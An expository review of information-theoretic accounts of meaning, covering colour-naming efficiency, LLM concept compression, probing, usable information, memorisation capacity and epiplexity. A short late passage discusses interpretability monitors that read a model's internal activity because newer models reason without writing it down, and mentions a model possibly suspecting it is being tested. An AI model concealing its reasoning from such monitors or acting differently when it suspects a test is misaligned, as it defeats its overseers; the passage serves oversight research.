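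The languages were close to the theoretical limit. Their average deviation from the best possible trade-off was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms. The theory also predicted the categories themselves. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference between real and predicted categories was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the rival. These scores are for languages the team left out when estimating how often speakers need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, add that small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages.

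This is the best evidence for the view, because one relevance variable and one adjustable number predict where speakers of many unrelated languages draw boundaries between colours. But much of the content comes from the model of human vision. With a different relevance variable Y, the same colours can fall into different groups. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes an attempt to group colours by how well they identify objects in photographs, such as apples and bananas. The attempt had some success but also shortcomings.

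Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that efficient naming does not require human biology. They trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. As long as the networks had to use discrete symbols, their vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do.

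Researchers have since applied the method to systems of grammatical person, tense, and words such as "this" and "that" (*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, 2026). The method is harder to apply to things that, unlike colours, do not shade into one another. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to model the imprecision in a speaker's idea of a relative, such as an aunt, and without that imprecision the colour model has no obvious equivalent for kinship terms.

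### Colour names in language models

Imel and Zaslavsky gave the colour test to 39 language models in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (2025). They presented each of the 330 chips as three numbers for its red, green and blue content, or as an image if the model could process images, and asked for an English colour term. Many models did badly, often using a simpler colour vocabulary than English. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched neither English nor the theoretical limit well. Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3, both from Google, came close to English.

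A model could do well on this test by copying the English in its training data, so Imel and Zaslavsky also used invented words. They showed a model some sets of three numbers with random labels such as "Tovo", without mentioning that the numbers stood for colours, and asked it to label all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Psychologists had already run a similar experiment with people, in which random vocabularies came to resemble those of real languages.

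The models' vocabularies also became more efficient, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini 2.0 produced efficient vocabularies across the full range of complexity in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones. When the researchers shifted Gemini's labels around the colour wheel, efficiency fell significantly, so its categories suited human colour perception in particular. The results were less clear for the other three models.

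Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories that goes beyond imitating their training data. The experiment rules out simple copying of English colour terms, but the models may still have relied on what they had learned about colour from text, since web pages often specify colours by their red, green and blue values. When the researchers tried circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, Gemini had trouble when the circles were described by pairs of numbers and formed regular categories only from images. They suggest that this is because no text online connects such numbers with what they describe. If so, the success with colours probably depends partly on text that connects colours with their numerical values.

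### Do language models compress more efficiently than people?

Colour is a small domain with an obvious relevance variable. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on a much wider range of concepts. It used three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people rated how well items fit categories such as furniture and birds. The experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

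The team took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders, which predict the next token, but some were encoders, which process a whole text at once to represent it. The baselines were the older word2vec and a similar method, GloVe. For each model, the team used the k-means algorithm to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

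All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the fixed vectors at the input and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an encoder with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. However, the individual scores for fixed vectors in the paper's appendix are all below 0.3, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Some of the appendix's normalised mutual information scores are negative, which is impossible, so its columns may be mislabelled. The agreement seems real, but its size is uncertain.

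Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models captured typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the vector for "robin" might be closer to the one for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. In most decoders, the correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. Word2vec did better, at 0.35 to 0.44 across experiments, and the text encoders of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, reached 0.53 on the smallest set of items. Correlations were generally weaker in the layers that best separated the categories. These results suggest that closeness between vectors carries little information about typicality, but a model may represent it in some other way.

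The team examined 57 versions of OLMo-7B saved during training to see how these categories developed. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first fifth of training, then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from near the end of the network towards the middle as training went on.

The paper's most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues gave each set of categories C a score, where lower is better:

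L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

The first term measures complexity and the second measures distortion. With β = 1, the groups from every model scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models "aggressively compress" while people keep inefficient categories that preserve nuance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, a 2026 review, repeats this conclusion as an established finding.

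### What the efficiency score measures

That conclusion does not follow, because k-means finds groups by minimising the squared distance from items to their group's centre, which is the distortion. People's categories come without vectors, so they have to be scored using the model's vectors. The score then compares groups that an algorithm fitted to those vectors with groups that people formed without seeing them.

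For example, suppose a poor model places the four animals on a line according to spelling, with the robin at 0, the trout at 1, the sparrow at 4 and the salmon at 5. K-means groups the robin with the trout and the sparrow with the salmon. With β = 1, the scores are:

| Categories | Complexity | Distortion | Score L |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: robin, trout / sparrow, salmon | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| People: robin, sparrow / trout, salmon | 1 | 4 | 5 |

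The model is far more efficient than people by this measure, although it cannot distinguish birds from fish. If we used vectors that placed birds near other birds and fish near other fish, the human categories would score better than the model's.

The result is not quite mathematically guaranteed, because k-means can miss the best grouping and ignores the complexity term, which is lower when categories differ in size. Human categories could therefore score better if their sizes were uneven enough. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, found that grouping a language model's outputs by a rate-distortion objective gave a better trade-off than k-means. A model's apparent efficiency thus depends partly on the algorithm that forms the groups. The score also depends on the scale of the vectors, since doubling every entry quadruples the distortion without changing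 the groups.

Shani and colleagues report that human categories also had higher entropy than the models' groups, but this comparison has the same problem because it too uses k-means groups. They found no significant correlation between L and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 13 models. They take this as a sign that people's inefficiency serves flexible thinking, but the result would be just as unsurprising if L measured nothing important about concepts. The findings on category agreement and typicality are more secure, because nothing in k-means forces its groups to match human ones, and the typicality test does not depend on how items are grouped.

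The deeper problem is that the researchers, as they acknowledge, "lack an external relevance variable Y" and use closeness within the model's own vectors instead. Human colour terms are close to optimal when Y is colour as people see it. People's other categories might also be efficient for predicting what an animal will do or whether a plant is safe to eat, and L would not detect this.

### Relevance from training

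A defender of the compression view can reply that Y need not be arbitrary for a trained model, because the training objective determines it. Armano makes this point for supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict a target from an input. Information in the input is relevant if it helps to predict the target, and the rest is noise. If we train one network to label the four animals as birds or fish and another to report whether their names begin with "s", the networks have different relevance variables because we trained them differently, regardless of what an observer later measures.

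*Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) builds the bottleneck directly into training to shorten the reasoning that language models write before answering a question. The relevance variable is the correct answer. The standard method assumes that all information about the question reaches the answer through the compressed description, but a transformer can still use the question directly. The paper therefore replaces I(T;Y) with I(Y;T|X), which measures only the information about the answer that the reasoning adds to the question. In practice, training rewards correct answers and penalizes each token of reasoning according to its surprisal under a second language model. With mild compression, one model's reasoning became about 24% shorter, and its average score on mathematics tests rose by 1.5 points.

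This reply answers the objection that an observer always chooses Y, but it does not show that models are more efficient than people. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare how well human categories and a model's groups predict the model's actual training target, which L leaves out.

Ordinary training also differs from the bottleneck method in that it rewards accurate prediction but usually does not penalise I(X;T). A network may therefore keep information that is irrelevant to its target, and researchers disagree about whether networks tend to discard it. Many models also have more than one target. In one model that Imel and Zaslavsky tested, agreement with English colour terms rose only slightly while the model learned to predict text, and most of the improvement came later, when it learned to follow instructions.

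In a language model's initial training, the relevance variable is the text that comes next, such as "bird" after "A robin is a kind of" or "r" after "The first letter of robin is". To predict both well, a model has to keep information about what a robin is and how the word is spelled, so the training objective does not identify either one as the meaning of "robin".

The relabelling argument applies even to a narrow target. A network that predicts rain from air pressure would need to keep exactly the same information about the pressure if someone swapped the labels "rain" and "dry" throughout its training data.

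## The view that information depends on who has to extract it

Mutual information counts everything an observer could work out from a signal, however hard the calculation. The bottleneck method uses mutual information, so it also counts information that no real system could extract. This became a problem when researchers began using probes to find out what language models represent about grammar.

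For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict a word's part of speech from a model's vector for that word. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb elsewhere. A probe that receives just the vector for "love" can reliably distinguish the two uses only if the vector also depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers have often taken a probe's success as evidence that the model encodes grammar.

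### Why BERT's vectors contain no more grammar than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Let R be the representation of a word and Y its part of speech. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe q gives a lower bound:

I(R;Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|R)

Here H_q(Y|R) is the probe's average surprisal at the correct labels. It exceeds H(Y|R) by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best probe a researcher can train, however complex, although the usual advice had been to keep probes simple.

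The same approach has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. They cannot carry less either, as long as no two sentences get the same vectors, because the vectors then identify the sentence. If S is the sentence, this means that

I(BERT(S);Y) = I(S;Y)

The proof does not depend on what BERT has learned. It would also apply to a network with random parameters, as long as the network gave every sentence its own vectors. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why it is easier to build a grammar program on BERT's vectors than on raw text.

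Pimentel and colleagues also ran the experiment, in 11 languages. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks as probes and kept the best. Some of the results for part of speech, in bits, were:

| Language | Entropy of part of speech | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | BERT's advantage |
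|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

A negative advantage should be impossible, because BERT's vector for a word identifies the word, which is enough to look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data, from which the probes could not learn this lookup. If they are right, even their best probes measured how much those probes could learn from the available examples, not the mutual information. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all 11 languages, but its largest advantage was only 12% of the initial uncertainty. The paper ends by urging researchers to define ease of extraction but does not offer a definition.

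### Control tasks and description-length probes

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had already asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. They proposed a control task in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "love" might always have label 7. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence that the representation encodes them.

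Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict parts of speech from a representation only if the information is there. They also object that the control removes ambiguity by giving each word, such as "love", only one label. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although people also learn words by memorising them.

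One of Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo, an earlier network that produces vectors for words in context, illustrates the disagreement. A linear probe predicted parts of speech better from ELMo's second layer than from its fixed word vectors, but a more complex probe did not. Hewitt and Liang saw this as a reason to prefer selective probes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear probe shows only that the information is more accessible in the second layer. Anyone studying what ELMo's layers accomplish will probably be more interested in that accessibility than in the total information, which processing cannot increase.

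In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured accessibility by description length. They imagined a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. The two-part description length is the number of bits needed to describe the probe plus the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. They also used a prequential code. If two representations eventually allow the same accuracy, this code is shorter for the one from which a probe learns faster.

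Suppose a language has 64 words, half of them nouns and half verbs, and a network gives each word a code of six binary digits. In one network, the third digit is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. A probe only has to specify which of the six digits to read, which takes log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits. Another network assigns the 64 codes at random, so the probe needs a table with one bit for each word, or 64 bits. Both probes are always right and both codes carry 1 bit about part of speech, but the second probe is about 25 times as long as the first.

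### Usable information

Yilun Xu and colleagues had meanwhile built ease of extraction into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by specifying a family V of predictors that an observer can use, such as all linear models or all programs that run in a reasonable time. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible outcome y. The observer's uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can achieve:

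H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that predictors in the family approach without reaching.) The usable information, or V-information, from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must allow an observer to ignore the input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

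When the predictors are linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, usable information is proportional to R², the fraction of variance that the regression explains. The studies of belief states in transformers reported R² values from linear probes, so they were already measuring what a linear observer could extract.

### Two lamps and a linear observer

The difference from mutual information is clearest when an observer has to combine two signals. Suppose a town has two warning lamps. Each is on at random half the time, independently of the other, and it rains exactly when only one lamp is on, so the weather is the exclusive-or of two random bits. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the weather from the lamps, so together they carry 1 bit of information about it.

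A linear predictor can only give each lamp a weight and add up the results. Let a and b be 1 when the respective lamps are on and 0 when they are off. The predictor's logarithm of the odds of rain is

w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

On dry days the lamps are either both off, with a score of w₀, or both on, with a score of w₀ + w₁ + w₂, for a total of 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. The two rainy combinations score w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂, which add up to the same total. A good predictor would need negative scores for the dry combinations and positive scores for the rainy ones, which is impossible because the totals are equal. Moving any score away from zero increases the average loss, because a confident mistake adds more bits than an equally confident correct prediction removes. The best linear predictor therefore sets every weight to zero and gives rain a 50% chance every day. Its uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the usable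 information is zero.

Suppose we also give the predictor the product ab, which is 1 only when both lamps are on. It can now use the score

k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1)

which is k on rainy days and −k on dry ones. With k = 10 and logarithms to base 2, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.001 bits, and it approaches zero as k grows.

| What the predictor receives | Mutual information with the weather | Usable by a linear predictor |
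|---|---|---|
| One lamp | 0 | 0 |
| Both lamps | 1 | 0 |
| The product alone | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Both lamps and the product | 1 | 1 |

Calculating the product of the two digits adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the lamps already determine it. But a linear observer can learn nothing about the weather from the lamps alone, and can determine it completely once given the product.

Usable information therefore depends on how a representation is organised, which mutual information ignores. If we rename the four combinations of lamps one for one, so that the first digit of each new name records whether the lamps differ, the mutual information stays at 1 bit but the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. This answers only part of the relabelling argument. If we swap the names "rain" and "dry", a linear predictor can reverse its weights and still extract 1 bit. Usable information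 measures how easily an observer can distinguish the two kinds of weather, but not which of them a given pattern means.

### How processing can help

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how large the difference can be. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it without the private key takes an impractical amount of computation. Given unlimited time, someone could calculate the message from the ciphertext, so both carry the same mutual information about, say, an enemy's plans. A program that can read ordinary language but cannot break the code gets almost no usable information from the ciphertext. If t is decryption, then

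I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Usable information thus violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues say that computation creates usable information, and they use this to justify machine learning's search for better representations. A network's early layers can perform computations that the final, simpler predictor could not.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no known practical method for an ordinary computer recovers them from the product. An observer limited to fast programs gets a great deal of usable information about the product from the primes, but very little about the primes from the product.

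Usable information still assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the family, which may take more examples than anyone has. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop this assumption too. Their observer starts with some beliefs, updates them on a limited set of examples, and then makes predictions. Pimentel and Cotterell measure how much a representation reduces the observer's average surprisal, and this reduction can be negative. Suppose the warning light has failed and is now unrelated to the weather, but a newcomer expects it to be right two days in three. The newcomer's average surprisal is 1 bit without the light and 1.085 bits with it, so the reduction is −0.085 bits.

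With unlimited data, Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell's measure approaches the usable information for the observer's family of predictors. With little data, they found that BERT's vectors made less information available than a much simpler predictor, because the probes fitted chance patterns in the few examples. With plentiful English data, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made more available than the other contextual models they tested. Treating the amount of data as part of the question is a substantial change from the 2020 paper, which they also co-wrote. The negative results for Finnish and Turkish, which were impossible under the earlier measure, are ordinary under this one.

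### Individual predictions

Like mutual information, usable information is an average, and Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a version for single cases in 2022. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, give the formula as

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) / g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the best predictor that receives the input, and g is the best one that does not. The expression has the form of pointwise mutual information, with the predictors' probabilities in place of the true ones.

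For someone who knows that the warning light is right nine times in ten, a correct signal is worth 0.85 bits and a wrong one −2.32, as before. Other observers can only ignore the light or treat it as 99% reliable. When they trust it, a correct signal is worth 0.99 bits and a wrong one −5.64, for an average of 0.323 bits. They lose the other 0.208 bits of the mutual information to overconfidence, as did the forecaster who believed that the light erred on 1 day in 100.

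Zhang and colleagues use the measure to find shortcuts in datasets. In one dataset, people labelled pairs of sentences as entailing, contradicting or neutral. T5, a language model from Google, could extract 0.969 bits about the label from the full pairs, and 0.289 bits from only the words that both sentences share. Shared words should reveal little about whether one sentence follows from another, so nearly 30% of the usable information came from the way people happened to write the pairs. A set of tweets labelled for hate speech yielded 0.649 bits, and a list of offensive words alone yielded 0.563, so a model could score well on this dataset by learning little more than which words are offensive.

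### Comparing networks and reading their outputs

Researchers often want to know whether two networks represent the same inputs in the same way. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that the answer depends on the observer. Suppose one network places four animals at the corners of a square and another places them at the corners of a long rectangle. An observer who can only rotate the shapes will find a difference, but one who can also stretch them will find a perfect match. An unrestricted observer would treat two representations as equivalent whenever both preserve the whole input, just as BERT's vectors and the sentence are equivalent in Shannon's terms.

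Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured how well they could reconstruct one layer from another using rotations and reflections, then with uniform scaling as well, and finally with any affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Similarity rose in every comparison as they allowed more kinds of transformation. Scores from two standard measures, CKA and RSA, closely followed the similarity measured with rotation and uniform scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), though the researchers checked this only for simple fully connected networks. A researcher who reports a CKA score has therefore, in effect, chosen an observer who can rotate and rescale a layer but not stretch it by different amounts in different directions. The study included no transformers, so it is unclear how closely the same relation holds for language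 models.

The observer's access matters as much as the observer's skill. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", to which the models had to reply in one word. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors and on their logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The results for LLaVA-7B on computer-generated scenes were:

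| What the probe receives | Colour of object | Material | Size | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits, in effect "yes" and "no" | 14% | 52% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 78% | 67% | 70% | 1.37 |
| Five times as many logits | 80% | 74% | 81% | 1.00 |
| Internal vectors from the best layer | 81% | 80% | 85% | 0.66 |

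The word "yes" carries at most one bit, but the scores of tokens that the model did not choose carry much more information. Some of that information comes from the question, which often names the colour, but the probes could also recover properties of the object that the question had not mentioned. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probes only the 20 highest scores for each question, which is all that many commercial services provide, the probes still recovered the colour in up to 56% of cases and the size in up to 71%.

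Another comparison shows why it is hard to rank observers as stronger or weaker in general. The researchers used a tuned lens to turn Qwen3-VL's internal vectors at each layer into provisional scores for "yes" and "no". A linear probe given these scores correctly classified whether a photograph contained a person 75% of the time, and a small convolutional network did so 90% of the time. When the probes also received the scores for variants such as "Yes" and "NO", the linear probe rose to 91% and the convolutional network fell to 83%. A more flexible predictor can do worse in practice because training on the available examples may not find its best solution.

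### Tools that translate activity into text

A probe detects only the property a researcher trained it to detect. Some newer tools let researchers read a network's internal activity without choosing a property in advance. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) uses a single linear map at each layer to find tokens for the concepts that a model represents there, and filters out tokens that are probably spurious. The lens is a fairly weak observer, since a linear map cannot do much reasoning of its own.

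Natural language autoencoders are far more powerful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One copy of a language model receives an internal vector h and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

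loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction‖²

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, this method is indirect because nobody knows what a vector encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. A reconstruction, however, can be checked against the original vector.

The loss does not require the description to be true or to make sense to a person, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To start them off in ordinary English, the team first trained them on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text leading up to each vector. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the figure only slightly, which is good evidence against a private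 code.

Two other results suggest that the descriptions reflect the model's activity. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of one vector mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits. They then reconstructed a vector from each version of the description and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

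However, a language model that writes descriptions also draws on a great deal of its own knowledge. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The vector could have encoded only "Korean history", and the describing model could have supplied a plausible title from memory. Claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about details, as expected if the vector supplies the theme and the describing model fills in the rest. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting false claims harmed reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but this test was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

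A partial remedy, based on usable information, is to subtract what the observer would have said without the vector. A writer who always states that a text is in English will usually be right, but the pointwise measure gives that claim close to zero bits because it is almost as probable without the vector. This works when someone can check the claim against the text, but not for a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test", because no independent record shows what the model suspected.

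Anthropic needs to make such claims because its newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

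### The researcher's choices

Critics can object that all these measures depend on decisions by the researcher. The two lamps carry 0 bits or 1 bit about the weather depending on which predictors we allow, and a powerful enough probe can find almost any property that the input determines. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue more broadly that interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI systems work, treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were concrete realities. On this view, a researcher who extracts "part of speech" from a network has found a correlation with a category from a grammar book, which doesn't justify assuming that the category exists inside the network.

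Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice of predictors as "a feature instead of a bug", and Almudévar and Ortega call it "a crucial design freedom". This reply is strong for the choice of predictors, because mutual information also assumes an observer, one with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the probabilities, and hardly anyone is interested in what such an observer could do. In many cases the situation determines the right family of predictors. For leaks through a commercial service, the relevant observer is an attacker with 20 logits and a few thousand queries. Inside a network, the obvious observer is the next layer, although that layer may not use what a probe can extract.

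The choice of property is harder to defend in this way. In the town with street cleaning, the original warning light gives a linear predictor 0.531 bits about rain and 0.424 bits about wet streets. A researcher who trained a probe only for wet streets might therefore conclude that the light represents them. Choosing the property with the most usable information would not help, because that property would be the state of the light itself, as it was when we looked for the highest entry in the light's s-vector.

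## Measuring how much a model has learned

Usable information always concerns a property that someone has chosen, such as rain or part of speech. We could instead ask how much a model has learned in total. An answer in bits would let us compare a chess program with a language model without first deciding what each should have learned, but it isn't obvious which bits to count.

A model's file size does not measure how much it has learned, because a network has as many parameters before training as after it. The amount of training data does not measure this either, since a network could train on a billion coin tosses without getting any better at predicting the next one.

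### Memorisation and storage capacity

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can store. The researchers trained small GPT-style transformers on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, each network memorised more, until it reached a limit that they call its capacity. In the August 2025 version of the paper, the average capacity is 3.51 bits per parameter for networks with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for those with 32-bit parameters.

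At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store around 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of data, so it could have memorised only a tiny fraction of that data. Capacity per parameter varies between transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small transformers and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

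With real text, a model can also predict well because it has learned something general. A model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model M with a reference model R, which represents general knowledge of the source. The number of bits that M has memorised about an example x is

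log₂ 1/P_R(x) − log₂ 1/max(P_M(x), P_R(x))

Suppose the warning light was on one dry day. A reference model based only on the light's error rate gives dry weather a probability of 0.1, which is a surprisal of 3.32 bits. A model that has memorised the weather record might give it a probability of 0.99, which is a surprisal of 0.01 bits, so it has memorised about 3.31 bits about that day. This total excludes the fact that the light is usually right, because the reference model already includes it.

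For real text, the reference was a larger model trained on much more data. This makes the division between memorisation and general knowledge approximate, because a famous poem that both models had memorised would count as general knowledge. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual texts until the data exceeded their capacity. With still more data, they memorised less about each text and relied more on general patterns.

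### The puzzle of AlphaZero

A network can store many random strings without learning anything that helps it with new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, instead learned a great deal from what seems like very little information. It reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, asks where the information in such a network came from.

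Entropy is an odd measure of how much a model has learned. Training uses random numbers, but a computer can generate them all from a short random number called a seed. If the seed has 128 bits and everything else is fixed, the trained network has an entropy of at most 128 bits, because a fixed calculation cannot increase entropy.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, has much the same problem. A program containing the rules, the training algorithm and the seed can reproduce the whole network. An even simpler program could play perfect chess by examining every continuation to the end of the game, although no real computer could finish the calculation. Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for random strings, which contain nothing to learn.

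Sophistication, an older measure from 1988, is meant to separate structure from randomness. In one version, a string's sophistication is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. For 10,000 coin tosses, that set is all binary strings of that length, so the sophistication is low. For Grünwald's sequence with four times as many 0s as 1s, the description of the set must also give the number of 1s, which takes only about 13 more bits.

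Sophistication still assumes unlimited computing time, so anything that a short program could eventually produce has low sophistication. Gregory Chaitin's theorem on the limits of proofs about Kolmogorov complexity also means no one can prove that the sophistication of any particular string exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Adding a time limit to the definition does not help, because a short general-purpose interpreter with a timer would then count as the structure of every string, and everything specific to the string would count as data.

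### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues start instead from the two-part description length, which adds the bits for a model to the bits for the data given the model. They allow only programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and draw random samples from their own distribution, within a time limit T. For a random dataset X, the best program P* is the one that minimises

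|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with time T can use to describe the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

In the earlier example, a sender transmits the weather to someone who has a record of the warning light. Stating the light's error rate took 10 bits and, over 1,000 days, reduced the rest of the message from 1,000 bits to 469. Ignoring the fixed length of the basic program, the epiplexity of the weather given the light is therefore 10 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits. Over 10 days, stating the same light's error rate takes more bits than it saves, so the best program leaves it out. The epiplexity is then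 zero and the time-bounded entropy is 10 bits.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from real coin tosses. For a secure generator with n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to efficient programs has

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c

S_T ≤ c + nε

Here c is a small constant and ε is the largest advantage that any efficient test has in distinguishing the output from random digits. For a 128-bit seed stretched to a million bits, the measures give very different results:

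| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | At most 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of one output | At most about 128, plus the length of the generator |
| Time-bounded entropy | About 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | A small constant |

The proof turns a good compressor into a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient model could often save at least 20 bits when encoding the generator's output. No model can do this for more than about one in a million truly random strings, because there are too few short codes. Checking whether the model saves 20 bits would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure. Applying this argument to savings of every size and adding up the bounds shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. The observer can do little better than treat the output as random, which takes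 only a very short program.

Strictly, the theorem is about seeds of increasing length, and it assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe. An observer with enough time to try all 2¹²⁸ seeds could describe the output with the generator's program and 128 more bits. The time-bounded entropy would then fall to about 128 bits, and the epiplexity would be the length of the program.

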